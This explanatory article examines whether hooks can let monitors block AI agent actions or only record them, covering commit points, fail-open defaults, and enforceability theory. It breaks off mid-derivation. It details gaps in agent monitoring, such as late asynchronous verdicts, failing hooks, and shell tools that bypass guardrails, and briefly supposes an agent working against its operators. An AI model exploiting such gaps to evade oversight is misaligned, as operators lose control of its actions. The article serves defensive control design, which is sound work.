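# Can asynchronous observation hooks enforce control over AI agents, or only record what they do?

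## What a hook sees, and when

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment interface. The model only produces output. A program around it, the agent software, turns some of that output into actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. An agent may work for hours with nobody watching each step, so its operators often attach a monitor. This program receives events from the agent's activity and checks them against a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do. The monitor's result for each event is called its verdict.

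The monitor receives events through hooks, which are defined points where the system notifies outside code of an event and, in some designs, accepts a response. A synchronous hook makes the system wait for that response. An asynchronous hook lets the system continue, so a decision to block an action may arrive after the action has finished.

### One deletion, from model output to disk

Suppose an agent sets out to delete a folder of old build files. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Here the tool is the shell and the argument is the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which removes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent software reads the request, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which continues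 its work.

To run the command, the shell launches a small program, `rm`, which goes through the folder and has the operating system delete the files one at a time. A program's request to the operating system is called a system call. The Linux call for deleting a file is `unlink`, which removes one of a file's names, according to Arch Linux's manual page *unlink(2)*. If the file has no other name and no running program has it open, the system deletes the file and frees its space for reuse. If a program still has it open, the file remains until that program closes it. Once the files are gone, `rm` removes the empty folder and the agent software reports back to the model.

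A monitor could receive notice at almost any step along the way.

| Point in the chain | What the monitor receives | State of the folder |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call reaches the agent software | The whole command, as text | Intact |
| The shell launches `rm` | A program name and its arguments | Intact |
| `rm` makes a system call | A request to delete one file | This file still there, earlier ones gone |
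| The system call returns | Success or failure for one file | This file gone, if the call succeeded |
| The result goes back to the model | The output of the command | Gone |

At the early points, a hook can read the plan in a single line, but only as text that other programs have yet to interpret. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, a coding agent, uses this command as an example. A script that runs before the tool call finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns "deny", and Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. A monitor at the system-call level gets the exact files, but in hundreds of separate requests that don't show what they are for. Security researchers have nonetheless long favoured that level for interposition, which means placing a monitor between the program that makes a request and the system that carries it out. Garfinkel explains in *Traps and Pitfalls*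 that virtually all of an application's interactions with files and the network cross this boundary, and the lecture notes in MIT's *System call interposition* (2025) add that a monitor can be placed there without rewriting the application.

Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and some code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually finished before the operator's application is notified. In those cases, a monitor inside the application starts at the last row of the table, whatever its design.

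### Hooks that wait and hooks that report

A system waits for a synchronous hook's answer before continuing, whereas an asynchronous hook sends its notice while the system continues. Apple's *Endpoint Security*, the interface through which security products monitor a Mac, offers both kinds. A monitoring program can register to authorize pending events or to receive notifications of events that have already happened. Apple's list of event types, *es_event_type_t*, includes both forms for file deletion. AUTH_UNLINK is a request for permission to delete a file, and NOTIFY_UNLINK is a notice that a process is deleting one.

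Even a synchronous hook waits only for a limited time, because a monitor that never answered could block the program indefinitely. Events that need an answer carry a deadline. According to Apple's documentation for *deadline*, the system may terminate a monitoring program that misses it.

The same division appears in research on runtime monitoring, the practice of checking a program while it executes. Cassar and Francalanza (2015), in *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, define monitoring as synchronous when the system pauses at each event until the monitor acknowledges it. Under asynchronous monitoring, events go into a buffer and the monitor processes them later. An operator may have sound reasons to choose an asynchronous hook. In their experiments on a web server, asynchronous monitoring slowed the system substantially less than synchronous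 monitoring did. It is also easier to install, and a faulty monitor that never replies is less likely to bring down the system.

*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges monitoring designs on a spectrum from halting every part of the system at every event to halting nothing. In its example, a user cannot make a transaction before logging in. One intermediate design reports logins without waiting and pauses a component only when it makes a transaction, because only a transaction can break the rule. Under fully asynchronous monitoring, the offending component in the paper's illustration has already gone on to log in by the time the monitor detects the violation. Cassar and colleagues think such a monitor is highly unlikely to mitigate the misbehaviour it detects effectively. Offline monitoring detects violations even later,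 because the system writes a log that is usually analysed only after the run has ended.

Whether a hook makes the agent wait is separate from whether it runs before or after an action. Cassar and colleagues describe a design that pauses at transactions, in which the component halts after committing the offending transaction. The component can do nothing further, but the transaction has already happened. Similarly, when a synchronous hook runs after a deletion, the agent waits for the verdict, but the folder has already been deleted.

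### The commit point

A hook's verdict can therefore block an action only if it arrives before the commit point, the moment after which nobody can stop the action from taking effect. For an ordinary file on Linux, this is roughly when `unlink` removes the file's last name (open files are an exception, but one that rarely helps). Deleting a folder of a thousand files with `rm` therefore involves a thousand commit points, spread over the time the command takes to run.

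The idea comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect. Once a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. Gray calls these corrections compensating transactions. If someone is underpaid, for example, a second payment corrects the error and the first stays in the books. Gray distinguishes "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo once they have happened.

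For agents, the commit point varies from tool to tool. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, ask when the effect of a tool call may become permanent, and observe that common agent software treats the effect as settled when the tool returns. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The customer can cancel the hotel for a fee, but no one can recall the email, so its commit point is the moment it is sent. Software can delay that moment by holding the email in a queue.

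### Four things a monitor may achieve

A monitor may *prevent* the deletion, leaving the folder intact. It may *interrupt* what follows, stopping the deletion partway or stopping the agent before it deletes the next folder. It may *reverse* the effect, for instance by triggering a restore from a backup. Or it may *record* the event, which leaves the folder deleted and creates a log entry for someone to read.

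Interruption requires a way to stop the agent or the program it has launched, which a hook that only delivers notices does not provide. Reversal requires a backup made before anyone knew it would be needed. Even with a good backup, the files are missing until they are restored, and other programs may fail or act on their absence in the meantime. Only prevention is enforcement in the strict sense, which means ensuring that no action violating the policy takes effect.

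What a hook can record also depends on where it sits. In *Endpoint Security: How to reliably report file deletion*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer whose monitor receives an event for every attempted deletion asks how to tell whether the file was actually deleted. The reply is that a denied operation definitely will not happen, but an allowed one may still fail, and that a single system call can produce several events if the system retries it. A log written before the action therefore records only requests, and recording actual deletions also requires events from after the commit point.

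### The timing condition

A verdict prevents an action only if it arrives before the commit point, or if the commit point waits for it.

Let *c* be the time from the request to the commit point when nothing delays the action, and let *v* be the time from the request until the verdict takes effect, including sending the notice, reaching a judgement and returning the answer. An asynchronous hook does not delay the action, so it can prevent it only if *v* < *c*. A synchronous hook placed ahead of the action keeps it from starting until the answer arrives. This moves the commit point to *v* + *c*, which is after the verdict however long the monitor takes, unless a deadline ends the wait first.

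The following timeline uses invented numbers. The folder holds 1,000 files. `rm` starts deleting 20 milliseconds after the tool call and takes half a millisecond per file, so it would finish at 520 milliseconds if nothing stopped it. The monitor's "deny" verdict takes effect 300 milliseconds after the tool call, and the monitor can stop `rm` immediately.

| Time after the tool call | Asynchronous hook | Synchronous hook before the action |
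|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Notice goes out, command starts | Notice goes out, command waits |
| 20 ms | `rm` starts deleting | Command still waiting |
| 300 ms | Verdict arrives: 560 files gone, 440 left | Verdict arrives: all 1,000 files left |
| 520 ms | 440 files left, because the verdict stopped `rm` | All 1,000 files left |

The asynchronous monitor in this example interrupted the deletion and saved 440 files, which may matter a good deal to their owner, but it did not prevent the first 560 deletions. If it had no way to stop `rm`, all 1,000 files would be gone by 520 milliseconds, and the monitor would only have an accurate record of the loss. The result also depends on factors unrelated to the monitor's quality, such as the number of files. A folder of 20 files would be gone after 30 milliseconds, long before the monitor reached its verdict. A much faster monitor that answered in 15 milliseconds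 would stop `rm` before it deleted anything.

The synchronous hook also delays harmless actions. If the monitor had allowed the deletion, it would have finished at 820 milliseconds instead of 520, and every other tool call that passes through the hook would also wait for a verdict. Control requires more than a timely verdict: the verdict has to be correct, the system has to enforce it, and the folder that `rm` deletes has to be the one the monitor approved.

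### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for monitors that enforce long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked for a research plan. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could run his own programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, since it also has legitimate access and can run its own programs.

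The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a scheme in which the system checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do, such as read or write a particular file. Anderson sets three requirements for the checking mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case. The panel held that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.

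The panel applied this standard to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to that program's own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs relied on the operating system for essential functions such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. The operating system could not meet the standard as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson adds that a number of penetration exercises against the system had succeeded, and makes a similar criticism of every other commercial system then on sale.

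Timing is not among the three requirements, presumably because a mechanism that controls access to files normally makes the program wait for its decision. An asynchronous hook does not make the agent wait. Such a hook could be protected from the agent, report every system call and feed a monitor of a few hundred lines, and the folder could still be gone before the monitor returned a verdict.

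## Which hooks wait for an answer

Makers of agent software now document which of their hooks can stop an action. The fullest account is Anthropic's hooks reference for Claude Code, which in November 2026 listed 33 events at which an operator's own code can run. A column headed "Can block?" has yes for 16 and no for 17. The effect of blocking depends on the event. Blocking a tool call stops the tool from running. Blocking the event named Stop keeps the agent working when it was about to finish, and blocking TaskCreated makes Claude Code delete a task that has already been created.

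### Before and after a tool call

The main event for control is PreToolUse, which fires after the model has chosen a tool and written the arguments, but before Claude Code runs the tool. A hook on this event can be a shell script, a web service or a second model, and by default Claude Code waits for it. The hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask" (which puts the question to the user) or "defer". If several hooks match one call, they run in parallel. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code lets all of them finish and applies the most restrictive answer.

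A hook can block a call, but it cannot override a refusal. If the hook returns no decision, the operator's ordinary permission rules still apply, and a rule that forbids the call blocks it even if a hook has answered "allow".

"Defer" can hold a call for days, longer than any script could reasonably run. The agent's turn ends, and the pending call stays in the saved session until the operator's application resumes it. According to Anthropic, this works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive user and the model has requested a single tool call. If the model requests several at once, Claude Code gives a warning, ignores the deferral, and applies the ordinary permission rules to the call. An operator who must be sure that a call waits would therefore do better to deny it and let the agent ask again.

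A PreToolUse hook can also alter a call. In an example from Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications on the same agent software, a hook redirects every file the agent writes to a separate sandbox folder, so the original stays untouched.

PostToolUse runs after a tool has completed successfully. Claude Code waits for this hook too, but by then any files written, commands run and network requests sent have taken effect. The hook can still send the model a complaint or replace the tool's output before the model reads it. If a command printed a password, for instance, the hook can remove it. PostToolUse therefore runs in time to enforce a policy on what the model reads, but too late to enforce one on which commands run.

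PostToolBatch fires when all the tool calls in a batch have finished, and a hook there can stop the agent before the next request to the model. In the deletion example, this folder would already be gone, but stopping the agent would keep it from deleting the next one.

Claude Code also has a FileChanged event, which fires when a watched file changes on disk, whichever program changed it. It catches changes the agent makes to that file through the shell, which a PreToolUse hook covering only the file-editing tools would miss. But FileChanged fires after the change, so its hooks cannot block it.

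### Hooks that run in the background

An operator can mark a Claude Code command hook, which runs a shell command, as `async`. Claude Code then starts the hook and continues without waiting for it to finish. The operator can attach an async hook even to PreToolUse, where it receives the same description of the pending call as a synchronous hook. If the async hook returns "deny", the decision has no effect, according to Anthropic, because the action it would have controlled has already completed.

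That explanation fits quick actions better than slow ones. Suppose the agent starts a ten-minute backup and the monitor reaches a verdict in two seconds. The verdict would arrive well before most of the work commits, so the timing condition *v* < *c* would hold for that part. Claude Code would still ignore the verdict, because it ignores the decision fields of every async hook. The hook's script runs with the user's full permissions, so it could find the backup process and stop it directly, but the hook interface would then provide only the notice, not the means of stopping the backup.

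Claude Code passes messages from an async hook to the model on the next turn of the conversation. If the session is idle, the messages wait until the user does something. Async hooks can also leave a record incomplete. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, it kills any async hook still running as the session shuts down, so a logging script that is slow to reach its server could lose the session's last actions, which may be the ones an investigator most wants. Anthropic's remedy is for the hook to start a fully detached process that outlives the session.

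A second setting, `asyncRewake`, also runs the hook in the background. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code wakes the model immediately, even in an idle session, and shows it the hook's error message. Anthropic says this lets the model react to a failure in long-running background work, such as a test suite that breaks ten minutes after an edit. Unlike plain `async`, `asyncRewake` also enforces the hook's time limit.

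The setting delivers a verdict to the model sooner. It does not hold or cancel the original action, so what happens next depends on the model. An agent that made an honest mistake will probably try to fix it, but the verdict also alerts an agent working against its operators that they noticed what it did.

A hook that Claude Code waits for can also answer too late by accident. If the hook's script starts a background process to make the decision and then exits, Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly afterwards, and a "deny" that the background process prints later does not block the call. To avoid this, the script has to finish the policy check before it exits and leave only side work, such as uploading statistics, to the background.

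### When the check itself fails

A monitor is a program, so it can crash, hang or be missing. A check *fails open* if the action goes ahead when the check crashes or times out, and *fails closed* if the failure blocks the action.

Most Claude Code hooks fail open. Command hooks report their result partly through an exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes. Code 0 means success and code 2 means block. Any other code normally counts as an error in the hook, and the action continues. This includes code 1, which Unix programs usually return when something goes wrong, so a policy script that follows this convention may print a refusal without blocking the action. A mistyped file path also lets the action continue on every call, because the script never runs.

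Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for command hooks and for HTTP hooks, which send the event to a web service. The table below shows how this setting changes the outcome for a command hook on PreToolUse. "Continues" means the call proceeds to the ordinary permission rules, which may still stop it or prompt the user.

| What the hook does | `onFailure` not set | `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
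|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with code 1 and no valid decision | Continues | Blocked |
| Exits with code 1 after printing a valid "allow" | The "allow" applies | Blocked |
| Cannot start, for example because the script is missing | Continues | Blocked |
| Reaches its time limit, ten minutes by default | Continues | Blocked |
| Runs in the background (`async` or `asyncRewake`) | Continues | Continues |

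The last row follows from the design, because Claude Code has already allowed the action to proceed by the time it could detect that a background hook has failed.

The defaults also vary by hook type and machine. A policy server that returns "403 Forbidden" to an HTTP hook does not block anything by default, because Claude Code treats that response as a failed request. To block the call, the server must report success and put the denial in the response body. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, some failing PreToolUse hooks do block the call. These hooks stop blocking on failure once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it, so Anthropic recommends setting `onFailure` explicitly.

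In the Agent SDK, a hook can be a callback, a function inside the operator's own application. If a PreToolUse callback exceeds its time limit, Claude Code blocks the tool call. If the callback crashes, the call continues unless the operator has set the failure option to block. According to Anthropic, a callback that catches its own error and returns an empty answer does not count as failing. A guard should therefore let its errors through to the agent software, although many programmers habitually catch every error to keep an application running.

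Failing closed may not be right for every check. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its hook catches every harmful call when it works but fails on one call in a thousand. Failing closed would stop two calls a day, nearly all of them harmless. If failures strike at random, failing open would let through one harmful call every 5,000 days, or about 14 years. Many operators would accept that risk. But a mistyped path makes the hook fail on every call, and failing open would then let through a harmful call every five days. Failures may also depend on what the agent does, since a command that overloads the machine can slow the monitor running on it. If the hook fails closed, the agent gains no advantage from causing such a failure.

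According to the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, exit code 2 from a hook blocks the action, but after any other non-zero code the action proceeds, "fail-open by default". In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a hook meant to stop `git push`, the command that publishes code to a shared server, had let it through. The hook had run and returned "deny", but its output was not valid JSON, the structured text format Cursor expects. Someone replied to confirm the fault, called failing open the wrong default for security hooks, and said the team had been told.

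*Agent Shell hard-locks*, another thread on the same forum, describes the opposite problem. A user had set a shell hook to fail closed, so when the component that launches hooks was not ready and the hook could not start, Cursor refused the agent's shell commands. Hooks could often launch again some minutes later without a restart. The setting worked as designed, but it blocked commands for a reason unrelated to what the agent had tried to do.

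### Three conditions for blocking

Under these rules, a hook can enforce a policy on an action only if it fires before the action's commit point, the system waits for its answer, and the system blocks the action if the hook fails to answer. A PostToolUse hook on a deletion fires too late, the system doesn't wait for an async PreToolUse hook, and an ordinary PreToolUse hook with default settings doesn't block the deletion if it fails to answer. All three can be useful, and the last will stop many bad commands, but none of them guarantees that every forbidden deletion is prevented.

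A hook that meets all three conditions may still miss some routes to the action. Anthropic calls the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook "best-effort" and recommends permission rules instead for a hard allow or deny.

### Checks that run alongside the agent

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, some checks called "guardrails" make the agent wait and others don't. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail checks the user's request and can stop the run by raising an error called a tripwire. By default, it runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may already have called tools by the time the guardrail finishes, and the tripwire stops only the steps that remain. If the operator sets `runInParallel` to false, the guardrail finishes before the model starts.

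OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends parallel checks when low latency matters more than avoiding "speculative work", and blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. If an agent only drafts text, speculative work wastes some computation, and the operator can discard the draft. An agent with a payment tool could make a payment before the check finishes.

Even a blocking input guardrail checks only the initial request, and a harmless request can lead to a harmful tool call later. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, after the tools have run. The SDK therefore also has tool guardrails, which run immediately before or after each call and can reject it. A tool guardrail that runs before the call meets the conditions on position and waiting, but it covers only tools that developers define as functions. The SDK's built-in tools for running shell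 commands, operating a computer and applying patches to files bypass it.

The SDK's strongest form of waiting is human approval. When a tool needs approval, the run stops before the tool executes and returns its state, which the application can store and resume from once someone decides. If nobody answers, the tool does not run. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises that the system fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

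A separate OpenAI library of ready-made guardrails fails open by default. If a guardrail cannot run, for example because the developer named a model that does not exist, the library reports that the guardrail was not triggered. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". "Safe" here evidently refers to keeping the application running, so a developer who expects "fail-safe" to block requests when a check breaks will find that it lets them through.

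Stopping an agent's run does not always stop its tools. In Strands Agents, another toolkit, an operator can cancel a batch of tool calls before any of them starts. If the tools run one after another, a later cancellation still stops those that have not started. If they run concurrently, all of them have already started, and each runs to the end unless it checks for the cancellation signal and stops itself.

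Names can mislead developers more than defaults do. An early version of codex_cli_sdk, a library for driving OpenAI's coding agent Codex, offers hooks that can return "Block" and "Abort". According to comments in the library's *hooks.rs*, these hooks fire after Codex has acted, so the two answers change what the application receives but not what Codex executes. To stop an action before it happens, the developer has to use a separate approval callback. A single table column in the documentation can prevent this confusion. Snowflake's table of hook events for its agent has a "Can block" column, much like Anthropic's, with yes for PreToolUse and no for PostToolUse.

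### Blocking and notifying in operating systems

Operating systems have long offered both kinds of hook, often for the same event. On Linux, the strictest hooks call Linux security modules. The kernel, the core of the operating system, calls these modules at set points, just before it acts on something protected, such as a file. When `rm` tries to delete a file, the kernel calls a hook named `inode_unlink` before it removes the file's name. The module returns zero to permit the deletion or an error code to refuse it. If the module refuses, the system call fails and the file stays. Several modules can check the same request, and any one of them can block it. SELinux and AppArmor, which confine programs on many Linux machines, both work this way.

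The check runs inside the system call, on the thread that made the request, and the kernel does not continue until the module returns. The check does not rely on a separate monitor that might be slow or dead. The drawback is that the module must return a decision quickly, inside the kernel, using the information available there, so it cannot query a language model about the agent's intent.

Since 2020, administrators have also been able to attach their own small programs to these hooks with eBPF, a Linux facility that verifies that programs are safe before the kernel runs them. If the program that loaded a check exits without making the attachment persistent, the kernel removes the check, and later deletions go ahead without it.

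Fanotify, a Linux interface often used by virus scanners, lets a monitoring program outside the kernel decide whether other programs may access a file. Its permission events cover opening a file, reading it and opening it to execute it. The kernel suspends the requesting program until the monitor replies with "allow" or "deny". According to the manual page *fanotify(7)*, if the monitor closes its connection, as happens when it crashes, the kernel allows all outstanding requests. If the monitor hangs without exiting, the requesting programs keep waiting.

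A monitor using fanotify can block a program from opening `/tmp/build/report.txt`, but it can't block the program from deleting the file, because fanotify reports deletions only after they happen. Notifications wait in a queue that holds 16,384 events by default. When the queue is full, the kernel drops further events and reports an overflow, so a burst of deletions could leave the monitor with an incomplete list of deleted files.

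Linux's audit system is built to keep records and has no way to refuse a system call. It decides whether to record a call when the call finishes, so the record can include whether the call succeeded. A record can therefore show whether an attempted deletion happened, which is the question the programmer on Apple's forum raised.

The audit system does, however, have a setting for critical failures such as running out of room for records. The administrator can have the kernel ignore the problem, print a warning or halt the whole machine, which some organisations prefer to letting it run unrecorded. The kernel can also make a program wait while the audit system catches up with its backlog. That delay looks like a synchronous hook, but the program is waiting for space in a queue, not for a decision on its request.

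Apple's Endpoint Security offers both an authorization event and a notification for some operations, such as deleting or opening a file, but only a notification for others, such as writing to a file that is already open. To prevent such a write, a monitor has to refuse the earlier request to open the file. Authorization events also have a deadline, and a monitor that misses it is penalized.

Seccomp user notification in Linux can also make a system call wait for an outside program's answer, but waiting alone does not make that answer reliable.

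### A kill signal from a tracing hook

Tracing hooks let developers and security tools observe kernel activity. They generally cannot prevent the operations they observe, but on Linux an eBPF program attached to a tracing hook can send a signal to the process that triggered it. SIGKILL ends the process, which cannot catch, block or ignore the signal.

The kernel acts on the signal when the thread is about to return to its own code, so a system call already in progress may finish first. Some long operations check for a pending kill and stop partway, which can leave a half-written file, but a short one like `unlink` will usually complete. If a tracing hook kills `rm` during its first deletion, the first of the 1,000 files is probably gone and the other 999 remain. If the hook fires earlier, when the shell launches `rm`, the process dies before it runs any of `rm`'s instructions and the folder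 stays intact.

A kill signal can prevent a process's later system calls, but it isn't guaranteed to stop the current one. It therefore can't be relied on when a single call does the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a password over the network. Tetragon, an open-source security tool for Linux, can combine the kill with an override that makes the current call return an error instead of running, but only at points where the kernel permits overrides.

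The signal also does not stop work that the process has already handed to other processes. A database server that has received an instruction to drop a table will still carry it out after the client that sent it is killed. The agent software itself keeps running after `rm` is killed, and the model may respond to the failed command by trying another.

All this assumes that the eBPF program decides immediately, inside the kernel. If the hook only sends an event to a monitor elsewhere, and the monitor takes 300 milliseconds to decide before sending the kill signal, the process keeps running until the signal arrives. In the earlier timeline, 560 files had been deleted by then.

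### The interfaces compared

The table applies the three conditions to the main interfaces. Its last column shows what happens when the check crashes, times out or answers late.

| Interface | Before or after the action | Does the system wait? | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, PreToolUse | Before | Yes | Continues to permission rules; blocks if `onFailure` is `"block"` |
| Claude Code, PreToolUse marked `async` | Notice goes out before | No | Action unaffected |
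| Claude Code, PostToolUse | After | Yes, before the agent goes on | Tool has already run |
| Agent SDK callback on PreToolUse | Before | Yes | Timeout blocks; crash continues unless set to block |
| Cursor, shell command hook | Before | Yes | Goes ahead by default; can fail closed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel input guardrail | Alongside the agent | No | Tools may already have run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, human approval | Before | Yes | No approval, no tool call |
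| Linux security module | Before | Yes, inside the system call | No check if the module or program is not loaded |
| Fanotify permission event | Before opening, reading or executing | Yes | Monitor's exit allows the request; a hang stalls it |
| Fanotify notification | After | No | Events lost if the queue overflows |
| Linux audit record | As the system call finishes | Not for a verdict | Ignore, warn or halt the machine |
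| Endpoint Security, AUTH event | Before | Yes, until the deadline | System may terminate the monitor |
| Endpoint Security, NOTIFY event | Reports only | No | Action unaffected |
| Kill signal from a Linux tracing hook | During the system call | Only while the hook's own code runs | Current call may complete; without the signal, later ones run too |

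## What theory says a monitor can enforce

The three conditions for blocking apply to one action at one hook. Many policies concern a sequence of actions, such as "send nothing after reading the customer file", where each action may be harmless by itself. Computer scientists have worked out which of these policies a monitor can enforce. Their models include the sequence of actions, the policy and the monitor's powers, and leave out most of the software.

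### Monitors that halt the program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and the step about to happen, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in a different run.

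Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Any run that violates it does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the run. This follows from three constraints on the monitor. It evaluates one run at a time, so each run must pass or fail on its own. It must halt a run that has broken the policy so far, even if the next step would have fixed it, because that step may never come. Finally, it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

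Access control meets these requirements. A rule that nobody may wait forever for a resource does not, because however long someone has waited, the next step might grant access. Information flow also fails, because whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends partly on what it would have output in other runs, and the monitor observes only one. In practice, monitors meant to stop leaks enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs.

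Schneider's example of such a rule is "No Send after FileRead", which forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. A two-state machine can enforce it.

| Current state | Next step: FileRead | Next step: Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No move available: halt the program | Stay |

The program reports each step to this machine before taking it. Sending two messages and then reading a file is allowed, but reading a file and then sending one message is not. The monitor needs to store only whether a read has occurred.

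Not every safety property is enforceable, however. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation can be detected after a finite time. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

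### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, also let the monitor suppress an action while the program continues, and insert an action. They call the mathematical model of such a monitor an edit automaton. The monitor can hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them once the series turns out to be valid.

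*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to agents with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A run that stops after the payment breaks the rule, but a later confirmation would repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation. A gate that must allow or block each tool call before the call runs can't enforce it, because the gate can't take back a payment it allowed if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment would also block runs in which the confirmation would have come.

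Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can. They can also enforce many "renewal" properties, which a run may violate temporarily as long as it keeps returning to compliance. A typical example is a database transaction, which may be invalid halfway through but valid at the end.

This extra power works only if the program can continue without the real effect. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's reply, and then decide that the message should never have gone out. Many agent actions are like this because the agent needs an answer from an outside system before its next step.

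### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider's main result and the edit automaton both assume that the monitor can stop the program's actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) drops that assumption. It divides the set of all actions, Σ, into *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and *only-observable* actions, which it can see but not stop. A clock tick is only observable, and in most systems so is an administrator's decision to give a user new permissions.

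In one version of their model, the system sends the monitor a request before each controllable action and waits for "permit" or "deny". For an only-observable action, it just sends a notification. These two cases correspond to a synchronous hook placed before an action and an asynchronous hook. An action's class therefore depends on the hook as well as on the action. On a Mac, for example, deleting a file is controllable for a monitor that receives the authorization event but only observable for one that receives the notification. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet et al., 2024), a study of enforcing data-protection rules in software, likewise ties the enforcer's powers to how the system implements its interface with the enforcer.

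Basin and colleagues' Definition 1 states what it means to enforce a policy under these limits. It uses the following notation:

- *O* is the set of only-observable actions, and every other action in Σ is controllable.
- *U* is the set of runs that can happen, finite or infinite. If a run is in *U*, so is every beginning of it.
- *P* is the policy, written as the set of runs it permits.
- *M* is the checking program, and *A* is the set of finite runs it accepts.
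- trunc(*A*) contains the runs that *M* accepts at every step from the start.
- cl adds the infinite runs whose finite beginnings are all in the set.
- ε is the empty run, before anything has happened.

The policy *P* is enforceable if some program *M* meets four conditions.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | *M* halts on every input in (trunc(*A*) · Σ) ∩ *U* | After any accepted run, *M* reaches an answer about any action that could come next |
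| (ii) | *M* accepts every input in (trunc(*A*) · *O*) ∩ *U* | If that next action is only observable, the answer is always "accept" |
| (iii) | cl(trunc(*A*)) ∩ *U* = *P* ∩ *U* | The possible runs that get through are exactly the possible runs that the policy permits |
| (iv) | ε ∈ *A* | *M* accepts the empty run |

Condition (ii) exists because rejecting an action the monitor can't stop would have no effect. Condition (iii) combines two requirements. *Soundness* means no forbidden run gets through, and *transparency* means the monitor never halts a permitted one. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing almost any policy.

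Basin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that has five actions: tick, fail, login, request and deliver. The monitor can stop logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe failures and ticks, which mark the passage of time.

Their first policy, which forbids logins for three time units after a failure, is enforceable. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it doesn't need to. It records the failure, then counts ticks and refuses every login until three time units have passed.

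The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and no monitor of this kind can enforce it. A run with a request followed by three ticks complies, because the delivery could still arrive in time, so condition (iii) requires *M* to accept it. The next event may be a fourth tick. A tick is only observable, so condition (ii) requires *M* to accept the longer run too. But the policy forbids that run, so condition (iii) requires *M* to reject it, and no program can do both.

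A monitor could avoid late deliveries by refusing every request, but this would violate transparency by blocking requests that the system would have met on time. A monitor that could make the delivery itself might meet the deadline. Hublet et al. allow for this with "causable" actions, which the enforcer can order the system to perform.

Basin and colleagues derive from these conditions that a policy is enforceable if and only if every violation becomes irreparable at an action the monitor can stop, a program can determine whether a finite run can still be extended to a permitted one, and the empty run is permitted. In practice, the first requirement depends on which action completes the violation. In the login policy that action is a login, which the monitor can refuse, but in the delivery policy it is a clock tick, which the monitor cannot stop.

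Changing the class of a single action can change whether a policy is enforceable. One of their policies requires that, after any failure, a system undo its recent actions one by one before doing anything else. The policy is enforceable if the monitor can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure can occur partway through the undoing.

Software can run the test automatically on policies written as finite-state machines, like Schneider's two-state example. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can become impractically slow as the policy grows, but a short policy for an agent should cause no difficulty.

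### A monitor that only observes

If every hook is asynchronous and the monitor has no other way to intervene, it can observe every action but control none, so *O* = Σ. Definition 1 then determines what the monitor can enforce.

1. By condition (iv), *M* accepts the empty run.
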